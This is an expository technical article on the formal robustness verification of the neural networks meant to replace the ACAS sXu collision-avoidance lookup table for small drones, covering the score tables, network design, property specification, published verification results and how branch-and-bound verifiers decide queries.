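# Formal robustness verification of neural networks for collision avoidance on small drones

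## The collision-avoidance system and the network meant to replace its table

An airborne collision-avoidance system tracks nearby traffic and, in the last minute or so before a possible collision, issues a manoeuvre to keep the aircraft apart. It is the final layer of protection, after route planning and air traffic control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed such a system for small drones, called ACAS sXu. It picks its manoeuvres from a large table of precomputed scores. Such a table is about 2 GB, which is awkward for small certified avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks that approximate it in under 1 MB.

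The network only approximates the table, so it can be wrong, and simulated flights test only a sample of the situations in which it might be. Formal verification tries either to prove that the network gives an acceptable advisory for every input in a stated range or to find an input for which it does not. Much of the work concerns robustness, which means that a small error in the input does not change the advisory.

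### The ACAS X family

Large airliners carry TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose logic is a long list of hand-written rules. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the FAA began supporting a successor at the start of the 2010s because the rules set off too many alerts in dense traffic and were hard to adapt to new aircraft. The successor, ACAS X, has several variants: ACAS Xa replaces TCAS on large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xu serves larger unmanned aircraft, ACAS sXu serves small ones, and ACAS Xr will cover helicopters and other rotorcraft. Unmanned aircraft climb and descend more slowly than airliners, so their variants advise turns as well as vertical manoeuvres.

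ACAS Xu is meant for larger drones and ACAS sXu for smaller ones. A spokesman for the avionics maker Sagetech put the dividing line at 55 pounds (25 kg) in Aviation Today's *Sagetech demonstrates successful test DAA system using ACAS algorithms* (2021). The distinction also depends on equipment. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, assigns ACAS Xu to aircraft that carry a transponder, broadcast their own position and fly in controlled airspace under air traffic control, and ACAS sXu to smaller drones with fewer means of detecting other aircraft and coordinating with them, according to its *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 147 Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2022). To make up for this, ACAS sXu allows for a future radio link through which small drones could find one another and coordinate. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision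 Avoidance System* (2022) contrasts this feature with the earlier "remain well clear" alerts of ACAS Xu.

ACAS sXu detects other aircraft by sensor (usually radar) or data link, estimates their positions and speeds, and issues an advisory if there is a risk of collision. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) lists autonomous flight and flight beyond visual range as the system's main uses. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the other aircraft is called the intruder.

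### How the table gets its scores

Engineers compute the scores once, on the ground, using a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing a series of actions under uncertainty. The model consists of the states an encounter can be in, the actions available to the ownship, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ one step later, and a reward R(s, a). In ACAS X, the transition probabilities account for random intruder accelerations and late pilot responses. The rewards include a large penalty for collision states and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

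Dynamic programming turns these ingredients into scores. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, write out the step for two open systems modelled on ACAS X. With Q(s, a) for the score of action a in state s, they start every score at zero and repeatedly apply the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

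The sum is over the possible next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each, and γ is a discount factor that makes the procedure converge. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it leads to, assuming the best action is chosen at every later step. The penalty for a collision therefore lowers the value of earlier actions that could lead to it. For example, doing nothing ten seconds before a potential collision has a low value if a collision would then be likely even with perfect decisions afterwards.

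In flight, the aircraft looks up scores in the table, but its sensors never determine the state exactly. ACAS X therefore uses a weighted set of possible states, averages each action's scores over the set, and takes the action with the best average. When there are several intruders, it combines the scores that each one produces separately. Because both operations need the scores, a network that output only the right advisory for each state could not replace the table, so the networks in this field learn to reproduce the scores.

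The table is also a compromise, because the optimisation balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of alerts. Katz and colleagues plot an example with a region where a collision is imminent but the best action is still to issue no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would prevent it. A network that copied the table perfectly would therefore carry the same risk of collision, so matching the table does not prove that the network is safe.

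### Seven variables, five advisories, two gigabytes

Irfan, Julian and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, carried out the main study of networks for ACAS sXu. The team, from Stanford University and GE Global Research, worked with an early prototype of the table for horizontal manoeuvres. Seven variables describe an encounter:

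| Variable | Meaning | Range | Grid values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | 499 to 36,656 ft | 20 |
| θ | Bearing of the intruder, from the ownship's heading | −π to π | 41 |
| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's | −π to π | 41 |
| v_own | Ownship speed | 100 to 472 ft/s | 6 |
| v_int | Intruder speed | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0 to 101 s | 10 |
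| s_adv | Previous advisory | the five advisories | 5 |

The first five variables determine the geometry as seen from above. The variable τ reduces the vertical dimension to a countdown, since turning doesn't change altitude. When τ reaches zero, the aircraft must be at least 500 ft apart horizontally. Anything less is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the event the system exists to prevent. The previous advisory is included so that the system does not order a left turn one second and a right turn the next without good reason.

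The output is one of five advisories. Clear of conflict (COC) leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre. Weak left and weak right are turns of 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns of 3 degrees per second.

The prototype's ownship speeds run from 59 to 280 knots, which seem odd for a small drone. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) covers small unmanned aircraft flying below 100 knots. Most of the prototype's speed range is above that limit, and a hovering multirotor is below the lowest grid value. The range probably comes from ACAS Xu, the system for larger, faster aircraft from which ACAS sXu derives.

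Multiplying the numbers in the last column (20 × 41 × 41 × 6 × 12 × 10 × 5) gives 121,032,000 states. Each state has five scores, so the table holds about 605 million numbers. At four bytes each, they take up 2.42 billion bytes, or roughly 2 GB.

The ACAS Xu table is nearly the same size, and the argument for compression began with it. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the optimisation first produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping states where the scores vary smoothly shrinks it by a factor of 180, to just over 2 GB. Any modern computer can hold that, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so they wanted a version that could run on older certified units and judged that less than 120 MB would be small enough. Memory has grown since, but not enough to hold the 2 GB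 table. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite 512 MB for the latest variants of one GE flight management computer.

### The network and its fifty parts

A feed-forward neural network passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each hidden layer takes the numbers x from the layer before, computes weighted sums Wx + b, and applies an activation function to each sum. The networks here use the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer omits the ReLU and outputs the five scores. Because the ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions within which every score is a linear function of the inputs.

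The prototype advises the action with the lowest score. If the scores were 12 for COC, 9 for weak left, 15 for weak right, 11 for strong left and 20 for strong right, it would advise weak left.

Training adjusts the weights W and biases b until the outputs come close to the table's scores. Plain squared error works poorly because the two best scores are almost equal in many states, so a tiny error can swap them. Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, which penalizes an error more heavily when it makes the best advisory look worse or another look better. In their ACAS Xu trials, the network kept the table's turning advisories in 90 to 94% of cases with this loss, compared with 72 to 74% without it. Irfan's team also used an asymmetric loss.

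The table's replacement is an array of 50 small neural networks, one for each pairing of the five previous advisories with the ten values of τ. Splitting the work this way saves time. A single large ACAS Xu network had taken 50 times as long as a table lookup, a serious delay for a system that may face 30 intruders and has one second between advisories. The array, which runs only one network for any given state, was slightly faster than the table.

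Each of the 50 takes the five remaining variables as inputs, with distance and bearing rewritten as x = ρ cos θ and y = ρ sin θ. Five hidden layers of 30 neurons follow, then five outputs. The memory figure in the paper, 792 kB for the whole set, can be checked by counting parameters:

- first hidden layer: 5 × 30 weights and 30 biases, 180 in all
- four further hidden layers: 4 × (30 × 30 + 30) = 3,720
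- output layer: 30 × 5 weights and 5 biases, 155 in all

That gives 4,055 parameters per network and 202,750 for fifty networks. At four bytes per parameter, the fifty networks occupy 811,000 bytes, or 792 kB at 1,024 bytes per kilobyte. Irfan and colleagues report a 2,600-fold reduction, based on a table size rounded to 2 GB. The unrounded table size gives a reduction nearer 3,000-fold.

The networks only approximate the table. Their scores have a root mean square error of 3.69 on a scale that spans 424, and they give the table's advisory in 94.4% of grid states. They differ in the other 5.6%, or about 6.8 million states. How much this matters depends on where those states lie, which the percentage doesn't show. Advising weak left instead of COC at the edge of an alerting region may be harmless, but advising strong right instead of strong left when an intruder is close may be harmful. The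 percentage also excludes the space between grid points, where the table uses the nearest stored state while the networks' scores vary continuously.

In 10 million simulated encounters for ACAS Xu, Julian and colleagues found an NMAC probability of 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with their final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, or 1,451 NMACs against 1,472 if every encounter counts equally. The networks reversed their advisories slightly more often. The difference in NMACs is too small to call an improvement, but an imperfect copy evidently need not be more dangerous on average. The network could still behave absurdly in a rare encounter without much effect on that average.

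### Three sets of networks that are easy to confuse

Verification papers draw on several sets of networks with similar names and similar jobs. HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, which belong together, have a column each here:

| | ACAS sXu prototype | Public ACAS Xu | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 50 | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Values of τ with their own networks | 10 | 9 | 8 | none (τ is an input) |
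| Inputs per network | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden layers | 5 of 30 neurons | 6 of 50 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons | 5 of 25 neurons |
| Advisories | COC and four turns | COC and four turns | COC and four turns | COC and eight vertical advisories |
| Total memory | 792 kB | under 3 MB | 442 kB | 103 kB |
| Best score | lowest | lowest | highest | highest |

The best-known collision-avoidance networks are the 45 for ACAS Xu. They were the case study in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers built for neural networks, and they have been a standard test problem ever since. Each has 300 ReLUs, twice as many as each small-drone network. They come from an early prototype, as the title of *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) shows, not from the ACAS Xu standard that RTCA published in December 2020. They also differ slightly from the final array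 of Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, which also has 45 networks but uses 45 neurons per layer instead of 50.

The 45 networks that Irfan's team tested for robustness are unrelated to the 45 in the ACAS Xu set. The team had 50 networks but left out five because the table advises COC everywhere at τ = 101 s, so a constant can replace them. Product literature also blurs the distinction between ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* presents ACAS Xu as a system for unmanned aircraft "such as delivery drones", many of which would fall under ACAS sXu.

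Julian and Kochenderfer built HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS as imitations of ACAS X because parts of the original were not public, and they released the tables, networks and code. Their HorizontalCAS fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, which removes two inputs and reduces the computation every analysis needs. The ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from zero to 600 knots, according to a comparison by Christensen and colleagues. A proof about HorizontalCAS shows that a method works, but it does not transfer to the 50 small-drone networks, which have different weights, inputs and training data. The sign of the scores also differs between the sets, so a property copied from one to another without adjustment may specify the worst advisory instead of the best.

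### The standard, and what has flown

The small-drone prototype predates the standard. RTCA's *Standards Oversight Committee Acts on Emerging Technologies and Safety Oversight* (2022) announced the approval of DO-396, the minimum performance standard for ACAS sXu, in December 2022, two years after the Stanford and GE study. DO-396 uses tables, like the rest of the family. It also introduced a smaller NMAC volume, which ASTM's specification adopts for encounters between two drones, so the prototype's 500 ft is no longer the only criterion. The European standards body EUROCAE has assessed whether the system could work in EU airspace and announced the study in its *New Publication* (2024).

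The neural version is a research proposal. In 2025, Katz and colleagues, several of whom helped develop ACAS X, described the logic of the ACAS X family as a numeric table and mentioned neural compression only as something recent work had explored.

In October 2018, GE and its partners flew ACAS sXu for the first time, making 53 drone flights over five days at Griffiss International Airport in New York State, according to Coffey's *Identified Flying Objects* (2019). The software ran on board some of the drones, and in other tests it ran in the cloud and sent advisories to them. Irfan and colleagues state that the flight-tested version used tables and that there were plans to fly the neural version. No report of such a flight has appeared since. Tests of ACAS X itself continue, most recently on Reliable Robotics' aircraft, according to Military Aerospace's *Reliable Robotics completes FAA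 contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026).

The 2018 flights also weaken the case for compression a little. A table-based system can evidently run on some small-drone computers, so those drones don't need the network, although it would allow smaller and cheaper hardware. Designers can also keep the saving and avoid the network's errors by adding a small list of exceptions that overrides the network wherever it departs from the table. Any proof about the 50 prototype networks would have to be redone for networks trained on the DO-396 table.

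## Stating what must be proved

The claim that a network "copes with sensor error" must be stated mathematically before it can be proved. Researchers mostly use local robustness, which requires the network to give the same advisory for all inputs close to a given one. This property doesn't specify how close those inputs must be or which advisory is correct.

### Local robustness and the four queries

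Write N for one of the networks, x for its five inputs, and label(N, x) for the advisory with the lowest score. N is ε-locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: label(N, x′) = label(N, x)

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs under some norm, and ε is the largest input error the engineer wants to cover. This definition compares the network only with itself. If the network wrongly advises strong right at x and at every input nearby, it is still locally robust at x. Irfan and colleagues therefore work with a second version, in which the expected advisory comes from the lookup table. For a box H (a lower and an upper bound on each input) whose grid points all have the same advisory in the table, they require

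for every x in H: label(N, x) = label(H)

where label(H) is that shared advisory. H contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier looks for an exception instead. With l for the expected advisory and y_l for its score, the negated property is

there is an x in H and an advisory l′ ≠ l with y_l′ ≤ y_l

The property is violated if any input in the box gives another advisory a score no higher than the expected one. Such an input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on it. Verifiers report SAT if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, meaning the property holds. The annual contest for these tools follows the same convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each specification file defines what a counterexample would be, and the property holds if no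 input fits that definition. The sign ≤ makes a tie count as a violation, which is the cautious choice because the advisory would then depend on how the software breaks ties.

Five advisories need four such checks because the expected one has four rivals. If the table says weak left, the queries are:

- is there an x in H with y_COC ≤ y_weak left?
- is there an x in H with y_weak right ≤ y_weak left?
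- is there an x in H with y_strong left ≤ y_weak left?
- is there an x in H with y_strong right ≤ y_weak left?

Weak left is safely the lowest only if all four answers are no. A single yes disproves robustness, so the verifier can stop. The competition's file format allows "or", so one file can hold all four conditions, but the verifier still has to rule out each one.

The order in which rival advisories are checked can save time. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) starts with the rival that scores best at the centre of the region, because it is the most likely to overtake the expected advisory elsewhere in the region. Lower scores are better, so if weak left scored 9 and its closest rival, strong left, scored 11, strong left would be checked first. A counterexample to that query would show only that weak left is no longer the best advisory at that point, not that the network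 advises strong left there, since a third advisory might score lower still.

### Norm, units and a separate ε for each input

The norm determines the shape of the region. Under the L∞ norm, the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one coordinate, so the inputs within ε of x form a box. The L1 norm adds up the differences and gives a diamond. The L2 norm is straight-line distance and gives a ball. The linear constraints that many verifiers accept cannot describe the ball's curved surface exactly. Because of this, Gopinath and colleagues, who grouped ACAS Xu inputs by L2 distance, could verify only the L1 diamond of the same radius inside each ball. Any counterexample found in the diamond is genuine, but in five dimensions the diamond fills only about 5% of the ball, so a proof leaves most of the ball unchecked.

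In defining the allowed input errors, units cause more trouble than shape. The inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second, so a single ε of 0.1 would allow about an inch of position error and almost 6 degrees of heading error. Dividing each input by its range puts the inputs on a common scale but doesn't make their sensor errors comparable. *Reluplex* reports robustness tests at five points of one ACAS Xu network under the L∞ norm. At three of them the advisory held at a radius of 0.1, and at the other two it held at 0.025 but not at 0.05. If these radii are fractions of each input's range, as is usual for these networks, 0.025 means about 1,500 ft of distance, 9 degrees of bearing and 30 ft/s of speed, and no sensor has errors in that proportion.

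Rescaling is also easy to get wrong because it often happens in code outside the network file. The engineer thinks of the box in physical units, but the verifier checks a network that takes rescaled numbers. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch an embedding gap in *The CAISAR Platform*. The ACAS Xu files that MathWorks distributes take feet and radians directly, so a box written for another copy of the same networks may need converting first.

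It makes more sense to give each input its own ε, as some published examples do. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* places an intruder 15,000 ft directly to the left, fixes the geometry and lets both speeds vary by 3%. The tool proves that the network advises weak right for every combination of speeds in that range. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) fixes the speeds and lets distance and bearing vary by up to 5% of their ranges, roughly 3,000 ft and 18 degrees. Both test the robustness of ACAS Xu networks, but they vary different inputs, so the result of one is almost no evidence about the other. Neither example bases its choice of inputs and ranges on a sensor specification.

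### A box derived from ADS-B limits

*§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, in the online federal code (eCFR), sets US limits for ADS-B, the radio system through which an aircraft broadcasts its own position and velocity. The position error must be less than 0.05 nautical miles (304 ft) and the velocity error less than 10 m/s (33 ft/s). Up to 0.6 seconds of delay between measuring a position and sending it may go uncorrected.

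In one example for the small-drone prototype, the ownship flies at 186 ft/s and the intruder, a light aircraft, flies at 142 ft/s. Both speeds are in the table's grid. The intruder is crossing from left to right at a right angle, 30 seconds from collision, so it is 30 × 186 = 5,580 ft ahead of the ownship and 30 × 142 = 4,260 ft to its left. For simplicity, we assume the ownship knows its own state exactly.

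The position error adds 304 ft either way in both x and y. In this geometry, the intruder also moves 85 ft along y in 0.6 seconds, which brings the y error to 389 ft. The velocity error changes the speed by 33 ft/s if it is along the direction of flight, and changes the apparent heading by up to arcsin(32.8 / 142) = 0.233 radians, or 13 degrees, if it is across it.

| Input | Centre | ε | Box | ε as a share of the input's range |
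|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 5,580 ft | 304 ft | 5,276 to 5,884 ft | 0.4% |
| y | 4,260 ft | 389 ft | 3,871 to 4,649 ft | 0.5% |
| ψ | −1.571 rad | 0.233 rad | −1.804 to −1.338 rad | 3.7% |
| v_own | 186 ft/s | 0 | 186 ft/s | 0 |
| v_int | 142 ft/s | 33 ft/s | 109 to 175 ft/s | 2.7% |

The last column shows the effect of using a single ε, which would have to be 3.7% to cover the heading error. That would widen the position bounds to about 2,700 ft either way, nine times the permitted position error. The heading bound also depends heavily on speed. For an intruder flying at 33 ft/s (about 20 knots), a velocity error of the same size could point in any direction, so the box would have to include every heading.

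The box extends slightly beyond the permitted errors at its corners. The speed and heading errors come from the same velocity error, so they cannot both be at their maximum at once. A proof for the whole box still covers every permitted error, but a counterexample in a corner might use a combination of errors that the limits rule out.

The box is also too small because the accuracy figures are, by convention, 95% bounds, and about one report in twenty may fall outside them. The regulation sets a containment radius of 0.2 nautical miles (1,215 ft), which the true position may exceed with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or per sample. A proof at that level needs position bounds four times as wide, and a wider box is more likely to include encounters that call for a different advisory.

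A box of this kind cannot cover errors in τ, the time until vertical separation is lost, because τ determines which network runs and is not an input to the network. The prototype rounds τ down to the nearest stored value. If the true value is close to 20 seconds, a small altitude error determines whether the 20-second or the 10-second network runs. The engineer would have to run the same four queries on both.

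### Why robustness fails at decision boundaries

Suppose the network advises COC for one input and weak left for another. The advisory changes somewhere on the line between them, and two inputs on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together and still get different advisories. Local robustness therefore fails at every input close enough to such a decision boundary, however good the network is. The table has decision boundaries too. A network that advised COC everywhere would have none and would be perfectly robust, but it would be useless for avoiding collisions.

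This rules out the simplest way of extending robustness to the whole input space. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, write that property as

for all x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: label(N, x) = label(N, x′)

Both inputs now range over the whole space, so any network that gives two different advisories on a connected region violates the definition. Athavale and colleagues fix this by requiring equal labels only if the network is confident about at least one of the two inputs. The network's confidence should be low near a decision boundary, so a change of label there no longer counts as a violation. They measure confidence as a probability, but the collision-avoidance networks output costs, so the natural counterpart would be the gap between the two lowest costs.

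*Reluplex* instead requires that each score change by no more than a set amount between neighbouring inputs, regardless of the labels. Both versions need two copies of the network in one query, so a query about a small-drone network has 300 ReLUs and ten inputs instead of 150 and five. *Reluplex* reports proofs of this kind only for small networks. The standard file format could not express such a query until this year, when version 2.0 added support for several applications of one network, according to Ladner and colleagues.

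Someone has to check the counterexamples to local robustness, because a changed advisory may be correct. MathWorks widened the speed error in its example to 25% and found an input where the advisory changed from weak right to COC. The intruder's speed had dropped from 1,050 to 765 ft/s, while the ownship's had risen from 955 to 1,064 ft/s. The two aircraft were no longer going to meet, so COC was the sensible advisory and the input box was too large. Gopinath and colleagues showed their ACAS Xu counterexamples to experts on the system, who accepted them as real errors but considered them short-range or borderline cases of little importance.

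Engineers can keep the boundaries out of the boxes, as Irfan and colleagues do by building each box around grid points that share an advisory. This leaves the strips between boxes unverified, and a network that approximates a table is most likely to err in those strips. Engineers can instead keep the box and prove a weaker property. Gopinath and colleagues define targeted robustness, which excludes one particular wrong label at a time. Where the table's advisory is weak left, a designer might tolerate strong left and drop the query that excludes it, but keep the two that exclude right turns.

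Boundaries between left and right advisories need closer scrutiny than other boundaries. In a nearly head-on encounter, the two turns are about equally good, but there must still be a boundary between them, and noise near it could make the advisory alternate between left and right. Local robustness cannot show whether including the previous advisory in the state prevents this, because the property concerns one network at a time and each previous advisory has its own network.

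### Agreement with the table

Agreement with the lookup table is a separate property from robustness, because a network can be robust but wrong, or match the table at every grid point and behave erratically between them. Agreement is easy to check because the grid is finite, so the network can be run on every state and compared with the table. The result is harder to interpret, because agreement can depend on which advisory the table gives. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) compared five of the public ACAS Xu networks with the tables, separating the states where the table gives COC from those where it gives a turn. The networks agreed with the table on 92 to 99% of the COC states but only 57 to 70% of the turn states.

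An overall percentage hides this because COC fills most of the table. The 94.4% agreement of the small-drone networks is also an overall percentage, so it may well hide a similar split. The ACAS Xu numbers probably overstate the problem, though. Boniol and colleagues used tables that take up 944 MB for each previous advisory, or 4.7 GB in all, while the networks were trained on a prototype table of just over 2 GB. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from comparing the networks with a table they weren't trained to copy.

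### Rules for named situations

Alberti and colleagues observe that research has concentrated on local robustness because networks often process images or text, where nobody can write down what the correct output should be. Collision avoidance is easier in this respect. Its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe a situation and state which advisories are acceptable. *Reluplex* contains ten such rules, φ1 to φ10, which became the standard test questions for verifiers. The 2026 competition still used them, in 186 combinations of rule and network. Three of them show the range:

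- **φ3:** The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 ft away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying towards the ownship (ψ ≥ 3.10). The ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more and the intruder at 960 ft/s or more. COC must not have the lowest score.
- **φ5:** The intruder is 250 to 400 ft away, 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, and flying in the opposite direction (ψ within 0.005 of −π). The ownship flies at 100 to 400 ft/s and the intruder at up to 400 ft/s. Strong right must have the lowest score.
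- **φ7:** Loss of vertical separation is 100 seconds away. The intruder may be anywhere within 60,760 ft, with any heading and speed. Neither strong turn may have the lowest score.

A rule can allow several advisories, which changes the number of queries. The network violates φ3 only if COC scores no higher than each of the other four advisories at the same input, and one query can check this. It violates φ7 if either strong left or strong right has the lowest score, so φ7 needs two queries. φ5 has only one correct advisory, so it needs four queries, as robustness does.

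Rules are easy to read and to argue about, but they cover little of the input space. The box for φ3 is about one part in 40 million of it, based on the input ranges in φ7. A box also bounds each input separately, so it cannot express some sensible rules. Boniol and colleagues add one such rule, for an intruder that follows the ownship at no more than the ownship's speed. Its condition, v_int ≤ v_own, relates two inputs.

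### The ten rules on the exact tables

*Reluplex* checked the rules on networks, whereas Boniol and colleagues checked them on the ACAS Xu tables. They had stored the tables without loss as decision diagrams, a compact format that can also replace the networks. For each rule, they computed whether any grid state met the rule's conditions and received a forbidden advisory. ACAS Xu has one table for each previous advisory, and the last column lists the tables that break the rule.

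| Rule | Requirement | Networks (2017) | Tables that violate it (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | Score of COC at most 1,500 for a distant, much slower intruder | holds on 41, undecided on 4 | COC, strong left, strong right |
| φ2 | COC not the worst advisory in the same situation | fails on 35, holds on 1 | COC, strong left, strong right |
| φ3 | No COC for an intruder ahead and approaching | holds on 42 | none |
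| φ4 | No COC for a slower intruder ahead and flying away | holds on 42 | none |
| φ5 | Strong right for a near intruder approaching from the left | holds on 1 | weak right, strong right |
| φ6 | COC for an intruder at least 12,000 ft away | holds on 1 | none |
| φ7 | No strong turn with large vertical separation | undecided on 1 | weak left, weak right |
| φ8 | COC or weak left with large vertical separation, after weak left | fails on 1 | none (one table checked) |
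| φ9 | Strong left for a nearby intruder, even after weak right | holds on 1 | none |
| φ10 | COC for an intruder at least 36,000 ft away | holds on 1 | none |

Four of the ten rules fail on at least one table. Boniol and colleagues confirmed the counterexamples by looking them up in the original tables. They conclude that rules proved for the networks can be false for the system the networks imitate, and they ask whether the tables or the operational expectations behind the rules should count as the ground truth.

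The failures are less striking when examined individually. *Reluplex* states φ5 and φ7 only for encounters in which the previous advisory was COC, and the COC table satisfies both. The two properties fail only because Boniol and colleagues also applied them to other previous advisories. φ5 also describes aircraft already within 500 ft of each other, the distance that defines a near mid-air collision, where it is hard to call any turn correct.

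The remaining rules, φ1 and φ2, fail within their original scope. Both concern the score of COC, but the decision diagrams store only the winning advisory, so Boniol and colleagues must have restated the rules in terms of advisories. Their paper does not explain how. Both rules also apply only when the ownship flies at 1,145 ft/s (678 knots) or more, which is above the ACAS Xu standard's limit of 600 knots. The tables are also not the ones the networks were trained to approximate, so a rule that holds on a network and fails on a table does not prove that the network approximates its own table poorly.

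Even so, the exercise shows why neither the table nor the rules can serve as the specification alone. The network broke rule φ8, which the table satisfies, and *Reluplex* reports the counterexample as a discrepancy with the table, to be fixed by retraining. With φ2, the rule was at fault. It failed on 35 networks, and the *Reluplex* team accepted this because the system deliberately favours repeating its previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. If a table breaks a rule, no network can both match the table and obey the rule.

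The table is the better reference for checking a compressed copy, because it gives an answer for every grid state and is what the standard contains. But if the table breaks a rule, that is a good reason to re-examine the cost model behind the table. The most important requirement is that the aircraft do not come too close, and neither the table nor the rules state it. No property of a single network input can express this requirement, because it concerns a whole encounter, including dozens of advisories and the movement of both aircraft from one advisory to the next.

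## How a verifier decides a single query

A query is the question of whether any input in a box produces a forbidden output. Tests of single boxes and analyses of whole encounters both depend on queries. Running the network on sample inputs can find a violation but cannot rule one out, so a verifier has to analyze the whole box at once.

The ReLUs make this hard. A ReLU is active where its input is positive and inactive where it is negative. If every ReLU stayed in one state across the box, each score would be a linear function of the inputs, and linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints, would settle the query at once. But usually some ReLUs change state within the box. Researchers call these unstable, and verifiers differ mainly in how they treat them.

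### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The score of COC is h₁ + h₂, and the score of weak left is always 2.6. The lowest score wins and the table's advisory is COC, so the query is whether any input gives 2.6 ≤ h₁ + h₂. Put another way, the margin

m = 2.6 − h₁ − h₂

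must stay positive. COC has only one rival here, so one query is enough.

**Interval arithmetic** replaces every number with a range. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. Their sum is at most 4, which gives a margin of at least −1.4. This doesn't prove or disprove the property, because the calculation assumes that h₁ and h₂ can both be 2 at once, but h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Interval arithmetic ignores that both neurons depend on the same inputs, which is known as the dependency problem.

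**Linear relaxation** keeps part of this connection. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, it replaces the bent line of the function with a triangle that contains it:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, the last condition is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding this condition for both neurons gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels. The sum is at most 3, so the margin is at least −0.4. This bound is tighter, but it still doesn't decide the query. One of the relaxed problem's worst points is (1, 0), where it allows a COC score of 3. The real network gives a score of 2 there, so the point is a false alarm.

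**Splitting on the ReLUs** removes the approximation step by step. Three cases cover every input:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.6.
- If both are at least 0, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.6.

This proves the property. The cases form a tree with three leaves instead of four, because the first case needs no further split. The bound is exact, since the margin at (1, 0) is 0.6.

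**Splitting the inputs** works too. The verifier cuts the square at x₁ = 0 and applies the linear relaxation to each half. In the left half, the margin is at least 1.27. In the right half, the bound is −0.07, just short of a proof, so the verifier cuts that half again at x₂ = 0. In the quarter where both inputs are positive, x₁ + x₂ cannot be negative, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂ and only h₂ needs a triangle. This gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5, so the margin is at least 0.1. The other quarter has the same bound by symmetry, so three leaves again prove the property. Smaller boxes help because they make some ReLUs stable and shrink the triangles of the others.

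If the weak-left score is 1.9 instead of 2.6, the single input (1, 0) is enough to disprove the property. Both neurons output 1 there, so COC scores 2 and the network advises weak left. The same point was a false alarm with the earlier score, which is why verifiers run the real network on the worst points of a relaxation to check whether they are real counterexamples.

Branch and bound splits an undecided query into pieces and bounds the output on each piece. The algorithms below are all versions of it, but they differ in how they bound the output and how they choose what to split.

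### Soundness and completeness

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. Interval arithmetic and the triangle relaxation are sound because they over-approximate the network's outputs, computing a set that includes every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot. If that set contains no forbidden output, the network cannot produce one.

A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. Bounding without splitting is incomplete, since it can stop at an inconclusive bound such as −0.4. Splitting on unstable ReLUs makes the method complete, because n of them give at most 2ⁿ cases and the network is linear in each. With 150 unstable ReLUs, there can be too many cases to check one by one, so the verifier has to settle most of them before splitting every ReLU.

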